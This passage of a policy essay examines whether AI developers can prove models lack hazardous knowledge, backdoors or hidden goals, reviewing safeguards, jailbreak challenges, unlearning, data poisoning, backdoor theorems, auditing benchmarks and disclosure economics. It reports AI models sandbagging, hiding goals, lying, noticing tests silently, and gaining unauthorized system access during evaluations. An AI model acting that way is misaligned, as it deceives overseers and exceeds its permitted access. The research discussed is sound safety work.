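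Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the decision required. Separate AI models called classifiers monitor what users type and what Opus 4 writes, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company also looks for misuse afterwards and pays outsiders who report ways past the classifiers. It uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. Anthropic said it might lift the protections if further study showed that the model didn't need them.

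Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, kept the ordinary protections. Its ratio in the planning trial was 1.70, although it scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks. So Anthropic didn't assume the property was present in every model, and it relied on judgement as well as test scores when clearing one.

Even with this assumption, Anthropic still had to show that a more dangerous capability was absent. Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to determine that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4 protections, which are for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. This was easier to show because Opus 4 was far from that threshold. But the gap shrinks as models improve, and eventually a company won't be able to rule out that capability either.

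### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this ability but would treat the model as High anyway.

With its safeguards removed, the model was better than its predecessors at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but did worse than the median expert with a doctorate. It was no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent a few hours with the model thought it could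 save trained researchers days of work. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

These results left open whether the model could help a novice complete the whole process. OpenAI was cautious because its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement looked minor, but several together could push a model past it. This is a good reason not to wait for proof, because if every model is only slightly better than the last, test results may never clearly show when the threshold is crossed.

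The decision required OpenAI to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up two stages of automatic monitoring for all the product's traffic. It also reviewed suspicious accounts, banned users who sought help with weapons, and tightened security around the weights. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such precautions, even though the company couldn't be sure they were necessary. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the same approach to other developers.

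### The companies' policies in 2026

OpenAI has continued to treat doubt as a reason for safeguards. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying very capable models until the company has built safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary High rating as ChatGPT agent. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities, the level above High, in its forthcoming model Astra.

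Assuming a capability is present is much less useful if nobody knows what safeguards it requires. When the framework came out, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The critic also thought the framework was not much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

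Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 8 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its model won't significantly increase the likelihood of users causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the less advanced kind of chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't guarantee it. It argues that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

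For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and one other officer usually decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company would prefer outside bodies to judge such assessments across the industry, but for now it mostly judges its own.

Anthropic now routinely makes this assumption for biology. It treats its newer model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and applies the ASL-3 protections. It still maintains that the model can't help make novel weapons.

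Anthropic has begun to do something similar for latent goals. If a model crossed its threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model with harmful aims. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Its current policy recommends limiting what such models can access, monitoring them and reviewing their code. These precautions could contain a model with a hidden aim even if nobody had found the aim.

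### Whether anyone can defeat the safeguards

OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards in place, users of ChatGPT agent "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had considered. This is itself a claim of absence, which testing could disprove but not prove. During testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards across a whole subject. OpenAI fixed all seven, but that didn't show that no others existed, and it acknowledged that people might discover new ones after release.

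Testing safeguards is also harder when nobody knows whether the model has the property. OpenAI asked people with no biology background to answer questions about making two biological agents, with and without access to the product with its safeguards on. With the product, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been unable to help much even without them. Testers can distinguish these explanations by giving another group the model without its safeguards.

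The best reply is that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbeatable. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) rejects a standard of 100% effectiveness. The company aims to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm and to repair failures quickly. In a public challenge against an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness within ten days, and it expects a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly known on at most 10–20% of days.

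People can check claims like these against experience. If jailbreaks turn out to be available every other day, Anthropic was wrong and can strengthen its defences. Attacks on a hosted model pass through the company's servers, where its staff may notice them, whereas a model's hidden knowledge may leave no trace until somebody uses it.

However, Anthropic's case depends on a novice needing dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the company admits some uncertainty about this. If less help were enough, a gap in the defences on one day in ten would matter much more. Quick repairs are also little use if a model connected to the electricity grid has a backdoor, because the backdoor might do all its damage the first time somebody triggers it. Precautions against this have to work before the attack, for example by keeping the model away from the grid's controls.

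Outsiders also need to be able to check the safeguards. A critic wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim by OpenAI to meet its own security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". If the law left such claims unexamined, the developer would have to describe its safeguards but wouldn't really have to persuade anyone that they worked.

### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers, account bans and quick repairs all depend on the company running the model on computers it controls. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these protections, which is why ASL-3 includes many measures against theft. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone that access and can't take it back.

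A supporter of the rule can reply that it requires safeguards suited to the kind of release. For a downloadable model, these would have to be built into the model or operate elsewhere. A developer could, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data. But to confirm that this worked, testers would have to show that the model lacks the knowledge and that a little further training wouldn't restore it, and the rule was supposed to avoid the need to prove absence. Outside the model, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, whichever model their customers used, but an AI developer can't make every DNA company do it.

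For highly capable downloadable models, the rule may amount to a ban until someone shows that the property is absent. Supporters can consistently accept this, since they think no one should release a dangerous model without adequate protection. But the rule then settles much less for these models than for hosted ones.

### Costs for harmless models

If 50 of 1,000 models have the property, this rule makes the developers of the other 950 pay for safeguards against something their models don't have. Those safeguards can also block harmless requests, which could reasonably infuriate users such as a scientist working on a vaccine. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, its second-stage monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose this balance because it would rather block some safe uses than miss dangerous ones.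 When Anthropic quickly retrained a classifier to resist new attacks, the share of harmless advanced biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The rule also gives developers little reason to make the model itself safer. A company might spend millions removing hazardous knowledge and still face the same requirements as a competitor that did nothing.

Developers can reduce the burden on users by keeping the safeguards narrow and exempting vetted scientists. Anthropic offers such exemptions, and OpenAI planned a similar programme when it released ChatGPT agent. Rewarding safer models is harder. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 and left open whether it could later clear Opus 4, but a law that did the same would make the presumption rebuttable again and bring back the difficulty of proving absence.

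A compromise would be to assume at first that the property is present, but allow weaker safeguards as evidence against it accumulates. In the earlier calculation, a developer that persuaded the regulator to lower p from 100% to 5% would need safeguards that stopped 80% of attempts instead of 99%. This would reward developers for removing hazardous knowledge without requiring them to prove that none was left. The regulator would again have to estimate p, but a mistake would be less dangerous than under a rule that let a model with a low enough p be sold without safeguards, because the model would still have some.

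## How far tests can show that knowledge, backdoors or goals are absent

A developer that wants lighter safeguards has to convince the regulator that its model probably lacks the dangerous property. Whether it can do so depends mostly on the detection rate of its tests. The law imagined at the start allows a sale only if the chance of the property is below 2%. If a model's chance is 5% before testing, a clean result brings it under the limit if the test has a detection rate of at least 61%. If developers can get a test that good, making them show safety is demanding but fair. If they can't, the rule amounts to a ban, or to a formality if the regulator is lenient.

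Researchers have been measuring rates like this since about 2024. The results differ a great deal between hazardous knowledge, backdoors and latent goals.

### Knowledge that comes back

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model can try to remove it by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make the model forget one subject and keep the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early method, which pushes the model's internal handling of dangerous material towards that of a novice. It also introduced a test that many later studies used, with questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Models do badly on this test after unlearning, which looks like evidence that the knowledge is gone.

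*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that further training on only a thousand examples of harmless text fully restored such models' hazardous abilities, whichever unlearning method the researchers had used. Harmless text can't have taught the models the dangerous subject, so they must have kept most of it. The researchers accept that any model can learn a subject with enough training. Their evidence is that these models recovered the knowledge much faster than they could have learned it from nothing.

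More recent work has found the same weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual definition of successful unlearning, which is that the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forbidden material. But two models can give the same wrong answers to every test question while one of them still holds the right answers in a form that brief training makes usable again. A review, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), concluded that existing techniques have a limited ability to remove hazardous knowledge thoroughly. Versions built to resist tampering were less efficient, less stable or worse at harmless tasks.

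A regulator should therefore give little weight to a model's low exam score after unlearning, unless the developer also shows how the model scores after more training.

### Models that never learned it

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on the full collection. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which judged whether they were about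 the dangerous subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The exam had to be fixed before it could measure what a model knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on unrelated subjects.

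Then the researchers attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, over 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Harmless further training didn't raise their scores, though it quickly defeated the best competing post-training method.

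This is far better evidence of absence than a low score alone, because the exam does find the knowledge in the unfiltered twin, which has the same design. The attack also lets the developer put a dollar figure on its claim. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. So the experiment supports the claim that $100 of further training gets an attacker rather little. It doesn't show what $100,000 would buy, but a regulator could name a sum in the rule and ask the developer to test up to it.

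The result may not fully apply to frontier models. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the original exam, so even that model didn't know much. The exam covers facts, but a novice making a virus would also need help with skills such as working out why a laboratory step had failed. A much larger model might also infer some of what the filter removed.

Access to a search engine is a more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. They point out that a person with a search engine could find such a passage unaided, so the model might add little. This is fair when the passage is easy to understand, but less so when the reader needs someone to explain it. None of the defences tested in the study, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training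 and supplied text.

A developer can offer useful evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, though it is weaker evidence than a transcript showing that the model has it. The developer can keep hazardous material out of the training data, train an unfiltered model for comparison (probably a smaller one, given the cost), and report how much effort it took to restore the knowledge. Developers of downloadable models need this kind of evidence most because they can't rely on monitoring users.

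### What the undetectability theorem proves

Backdoors are harder to rule out because someone may have designed them to evade the tests. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate on every sample the bank tries, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. They prove two theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

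The first theorem applies to any *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. If nobody else can feasibly forge a signature, the company can build a backdoored program that the bank has almost no chance of telling apart from the honest one, no matter how many applications it can feasibly submit to compare their verdicts. However, the theorem assumes that the bank sees only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden if the bank examines the program itself.

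In the second theorem, the bank sees everything, including the program's parameters and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Even then, no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored program from one without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model: one that uses "random Fourier features", and a neural network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network, or to solve a related problem in statistics.

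The second theorem doesn't cover language models, which have many layers, all adjusted in training, and produce text instead of a verdict. So it doesn't establish that a developer could hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from an inspector who has the parameters. Neither theorem shows how common backdoors are.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They aimed to prevent even an inspector with full access to the parameters from finding an input that triggers the backdoor. This property is weaker than undetectability, because an inspector might still notice the circuit. Inserting the backdoor also requires the ability to edit the model's parameters directly.

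The theorems are about a buyer who distrusts the trainer. When the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, the trainer has to show absence, and it has evidence that the buyer lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed method correctly, using random numbers that the buyer supplied or that several independent servers generated together. Such a proof would rule out the tampering without anyone having to detect it. However, it would take considerably more computing than honest training, and it works only if both sides have agreed on a method beforehand. Frontier developers design their own methods, and a regulator would have trouble judging whether a method was itself designed to plant a backdoor.

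Goldwasser and colleagues also consider making a suspect model safe without finding the backdoor. A buyer could train the model a little more, but backdoors based on signatures can survive that. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that for a classifier from an untrusted party, the risks of a planted backdoor "must be assumed", which is close to the view that the law should require safeguards regardless of test results.

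### Poisoned data and scanners

A more practical worry for language models is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker slips documents into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents throughout. Those documents would make up a share of the largest dataset about 43 times smaller than their share of the smallest, so an inspector who reads a random sample is that much less likely to come across one. Spot checks of training data get weaker as models grow, and a complete log of who added which files becomes more useful.

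Kaneko's own result covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned data, which mark the examples the attacker wants to set off the bad behaviour. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. The attack fails if that rule is too hard to learn. If the model can learn it from the attacker's examples, an inspector with as many examples can learn it the same way. An attacker who relies on poisoned labels therefore can't get the protection that cryptography gave the company in the bank example.

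Kaneko checked this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 triggers, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the inspector's reconstruction was right 85% to 93% of the time. With a rule from a family known to be very hard to learn, both accuracy rates stayed at about 50%, which is chance level.

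The inspector in the proof already has examples of the trigger, but nobody has any in the case of the contractor and the electricity software. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. In a further experiment, the inspector gathered examples with an automatic search of the poisoned model. This worked well when the trigger combined a few pieces of text, but usually failed when it combined ten. The search also used the exact output that the backdoored model would give when triggered, which is much more information than the electricity companies would have.

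Microsoft has built a scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, to check whether a model has a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If that detection rate held for the electricity software, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 30% to about 5%, whereas the evaluator's weak search lowered it only to 26%.

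It might well not hold, because the contractor's backdoor would add different security flaws to different programs. For that more variable kind of behaviour, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of only six models. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters. According to the same source, the scanner is useful as one layer of assurance but can't certify a large frontier model. The scanner also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but that is too few models to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

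Some methods can raise suspicion of a backdoor without proving that it exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that other people had built to misbehave when a prompt began with a marker about deployment. The method put phrases about deployment at the top of its list of suspected triggers, but none of them set off the backdoor. An engineer would find the list very useful, but a judge deciding whether the government had proved a danger would see some odd phrases and a model that behaved well. If a trigger is made of random letters, there may be no related phrases for such a method to find.

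A clean scan therefore gives a regulator some evidence that a small model has no simple backdoor, but not yet much evidence that a frontier model has no elaborate one. Good records could rule out more. If the electricity model's developer had kept copies of every training file, it could have examined what the contractor added.

### Audits for hidden goals

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran a blind audit. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed its automatic graders would reward, trained it to conceal this, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. This fits the idea that outsiders need deeper access, but the experiment had only four teams and one model, and the teams may have differed in skill.

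*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Auditors who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. This also weakens tests for hazardous knowledge.

Sheshadri and colleagues then replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat audits many times. They built 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter base, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers used two methods to plant the behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. The agent could chat with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It made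 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%, slightly below the 61% that the 2% limit required. Across the tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type of model to 51.3% on the easiest. At the lower rate, a clean audit would change a regulator's estimate very little.

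Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only used prompts, though they sometimes helped a lot. One model was quietly hostile to AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. But another internal tool, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

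These percentages may understate what an auditor could find by running the agent many times and checking each guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. But they scored the guesses against known answers, which a regulator doesn't have. All 56 models also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would give a false positive on a model with nothing to find.

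False alarms matter most in tests for goals, because a single output seldom proves that a model has one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared three lie detectors on eight models that had hidden goals and lied about them. Two of the detectors read the model's internal activity, and the third asked the model whether it had told the truth. When set to flag 2% of honest answers, each typically caught about 40% of the lies. At those rates, if 5% of a model's answers are lies, a flagged answer has about an even chance of being a lie, and an unflagged answer still has a 3% chance. So even evidence that a hidden goal is present is shaky until several flags support it. Asking the model worked about as well as reading its internal activity, which suggests that these models weren't very good at lying.

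Methods for reading models are improving. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a separate benchmark, auditing agents were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model with the method than without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings by other means.

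The finding about Opus 4.6 supports the worry that a model may behave well in tests only because it expects to be watched.

Understanding a model completely would reveal any hidden aim. Wasil mentioned that possibility in 2023, but leading researchers have since stopped making it their main objective. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

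According to Lindsey, more of a model's reasoning now happens without appearing in its written output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. So reading what models write will probably give developers less evidence, just when people most want it. The team's tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

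Some researchers doubt that inspecting a model's internals will ever be a reliable way to rule out deception. The essay *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* grants that a deceptive model could easily fake its behaviour and would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. But it objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and forget to apply it to inspection, which also has deep problems. The objection seems right if the goal is proof. A regulator working with probabilities can still gain from using both methods, provided that they fail in different cases.

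### Why planted test cases can mislead

Nearly all of these detection rates come from tests on properties that researchers planted. But a regulator wants the rate for properties that arise by accident in training or that a skilled attacker hides, and that rate probably differs for several reasons.

The planted property may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that researchers usually add it with a short burst of narrow training, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model. A goal that developed over months of training might be spread much more widely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a realistic test model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have natural-looking writing and internal activity. Its survey of earlier work credits Marks and colleagues with measuring how often the behaviour appeared, but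 not the other qualities. The three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' study might have been helped by traces that an accidental goal wouldn't leave.

Some published detection rates may instead be too low, because an auditor who misses a behaviour that hardly ever appears hasn't clearly failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 AuditBench models, candidates for testing a new detection method, really had their advertised behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of the 13 met this standard, which was fixed in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their main models showed their behaviours more than the untrained base did, but that is a much weaker standard.

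The new method worked on all seven of the remaining models. By the usual statistical reasoning, seven successes in a row give 95% confidence that the detection rate is above about 65%, which would satisfy the 2% limit. Few regulators would clear a frontier model on that basis, and they'd be right not to, because the seven were the models with the plainest behaviour. Sampling error is a fairly small problem compared with the possibility that the next model's hidden behaviour, if it has any, differs from theirs.

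Each AuditBench behaviour fits in a one-line description, which makes it possible to score an auditor's guess. Properties that arise by accident may not fit in one. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, so testers had found them before the incidents happened. But the testers hadn't established how far the models would go, and a benchmark that asks an auditor to name a hidden behaviour doesn't measure that.

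Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from cases that arose by accident, because they know only about the ones that somebody found and can't count the ones that were missed. Doctors can check a scan against a later autopsy, but no examination of a language model is currently thorough enough to provide a similar check.

At present, either side would struggle to prove that a test's detection rate on planted cases does or doesn't carry over to the model on sale, especially when the test is for goals.

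### What each kind of evidence can exclude

A developer can draw evidence from the model's behaviour, its response to further training, its internal activity, and the records of its development. The table shows what a clean result from each kind of evidence can reasonably rule out.

| Evidence | Hazardous knowledge | Backdoor | Latent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Help that ordinary prompting brings out | Triggers that testers are likely to guess | Aims that often affect what the model does |
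| Further training | Knowledge that returns within a stated budget | Very little, since some backdoors survive it | Some planted behaviours, in early results |
| Internal activity | Knowledge that a tool can recognise when the model withholds it | Simple triggers, in small models | Some unstated beliefs and lies |
| Training records | Direct study of the subject, though not inference from related material | Tampering, if the records are complete and honest | Deliberate planting, though not aims that arise by accident |

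Training records are the best evidence that a model has no backdoor, because they bear on whether anybody had the chance to plant one. Internal activity is the next best evidence, and behaviour is the weakest, since an attacker can make a trigger as hard to guess as they like. But a developer that planted a backdoor itself could leave it out of the records, so a regulator would want an outsider to verify them.

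Further training is the most informative test of hazardous knowledge. It reveals knowledge that a model hides, refuses to share or seems to have forgotten, and the developer can report how much training it took to recover that knowledge. Records of how the training data was filtered are good supporting evidence because they show why the model should lack the knowledge. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of absence if the model has gone through unlearning or might be sandbagging.

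No kind of evidence does much to rule out latent goals. Reading a model's internal activity is the most promising in principle, because it might reveal a goal before the goal affects behaviour, but the best prompting tools outperformed it in AuditBench. Training records are the least useful, because an accidental goal can arise from data and methods that look harmless.

Whether placing the burden of proof on developers amounts to a ban depends on which property the law covers. Developers could already meet a reasonable burden for hazardous knowledge in filtered models of moderate size. If they kept good records, they could probably also meet one for outside tampering. For now, requiring them to show that a frontier model has no latent goal would either amount to a ban or be a formality.

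### What would settle the matter

The dispute over hazardous knowledge looks the easiest to resolve. Researchers could repeat the *Deep Ignorance* experiment with a model near the frontier, spend far more on further training, and test practical skills as well as facts. If restoring the knowledge cost $10 million, few people would deny that the developer had shown what the law could reasonably require, but a claim of absence would mean little at $1,000 for a model that anyone can download.

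If someone proved that ordinary training can hide a backdoor in a language model, even from an inspector with all the parameters, then inspection could not rule out backdoors, and developers would have to rely on training records and safeguards alone. Kaneko's theorem suggests that attackers who can only poison the labels won't be able to hide a backdoor that well. But the theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule from examples, and a similar result about detecting a backdoor would help developers considerably more.

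Measuring how often auditors detect hidden goals requires blind trials on large models, with clean models mixed in and auditors who don't know how many are clean. Several independent groups should plant the goals, each using its own method. The detection rate on the hardest type of model would be more useful to a regulator than the average, because nobody knows which type a model with an accidental goal would resemble. If auditors detected 80% of the planted goals in every type without accusing many clean models, a sceptic would have to explain why the result wouldn't apply to accidental goals.

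Even that would leave doubt about properties nobody planted. Developers could reduce this doubt by storing each model with its audit reports and rechecking them whenever an incident reveals something new. An outside reviewer could then record whether the audit had found the property and judged its severity correctly. In the Claude incidents of 2026, audits had apparently found most of the properties but often misjudged their severity. After a few dozen such cases, regulators could estimate how often audits detect properties that arose by accident, although the estimate would cover only those that eventually came to light.

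## What each rule encourages developers to look for and disclose

A test with a high detection rate helps only if somebody runs it and reports the result. Developers still make most of those decisions, and the burden of proof affects whether a developer benefits from learning about its model or is better off not knowing.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have argued that sellers will disclose even unflattering facts without a law to make them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie, and buyers know he has counted the apples. If he says "at least six", they conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box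 is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

When there are many sellers, the one with the best product discloses its quality first to stand out. The silent sellers then look worse, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) calls this process "unraveling" and lists the strong assumptions it needs.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. In one of his examples, a regulated firm faces its regulator. If showing the facts costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is holding something back, the regulator should assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the firm does best to show everything. This is the theory behind the hope that developers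 who bear the burden of persuasion will fill gaps in the evidence without being asked.

Both results depend on outsiders knowing that the seller has the information. A seller can easily count apples, but a regulator can't assume that a developer has paid for a long search for hazardous knowledge. Suppose that half of the developers of the 1,000 models from earlier, 50 of which are hazardous, run a test with an 80% detection rate and publish only clean results. There would be 480 published results and 520 silent developers, of whom 500 never tested and 20 are hiding a finding. About 9% of the silent developers' models would be hazardous, compared with 5% of all models, so silence should make a regulator a little more suspicious but nowhere near certain.

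If 900 of the 1,000 developers tested, the proportion among the silent ones would be 30%. Silence becomes more informative as testing becomes normal.

Grossman's buyers also want the apples for themselves. But a company that buys an AI model to answer customers' emails has little reason to pay more for proof that the model can't help somebody make a virus, since the company would bear only a tiny share of the harm. For catastrophic risks, a regulator, more than buyers, therefore has to treat a developer's silence as bad news.

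### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to disclose what they find can go wrong, as Polinsky and Shavell (2012) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a firm doesn't know how much harm its product will do but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with good news publishes it, while a firm with bad news keeps quiet and looks the same as firms that never investigated.

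A duty to disclose prevents a firm from hiding bad results, so testing is worth less to the firm. Not testing also does less harm to its reputation, because when the law requires disclosure and firms obey it, customers take silence to mean that a firm hasn't tested, not that it is hiding bad results. For both reasons, fewer firms test. The public gets every result from a smaller number of tests, and Polinsky and Shavell prove that this can be better or worse than getting only the good results from a larger number. They couldn't find a simple condition that determines which.

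Matthews and Postlewaite raised the problem in 1985. Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found.

The theory is mixed. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) finds that sellers who may stay silent investigate too much, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. One reason is that some information is "mere foreknowledge", which changes who profits from a sale without making anything more valuable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers before investigating, as AI developers usually do. Learning that a model is hazardous is also more than foreknowledge, because the developer can then fix the model or keep it off the market. Excessive testing therefore seems a minor concern for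 AI models.

Polinsky and Shavell describe two situations in which the dilemma disappears. If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should clearly require them to disclose the results. And under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, the two disclosure rules are equivalent because customers know the firm will compensate them. Frontier model developers are in neither situation. Regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test, and a catastrophe could cause more harm than the developer could pay for.

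### One test under four rules

Suppose a developer that cares only about money would earn $1 billion from releasing a model, and there is a 5% chance that the model has hazardous knowledge. A test for that knowledge costs $10 million, detects it 80% of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm.

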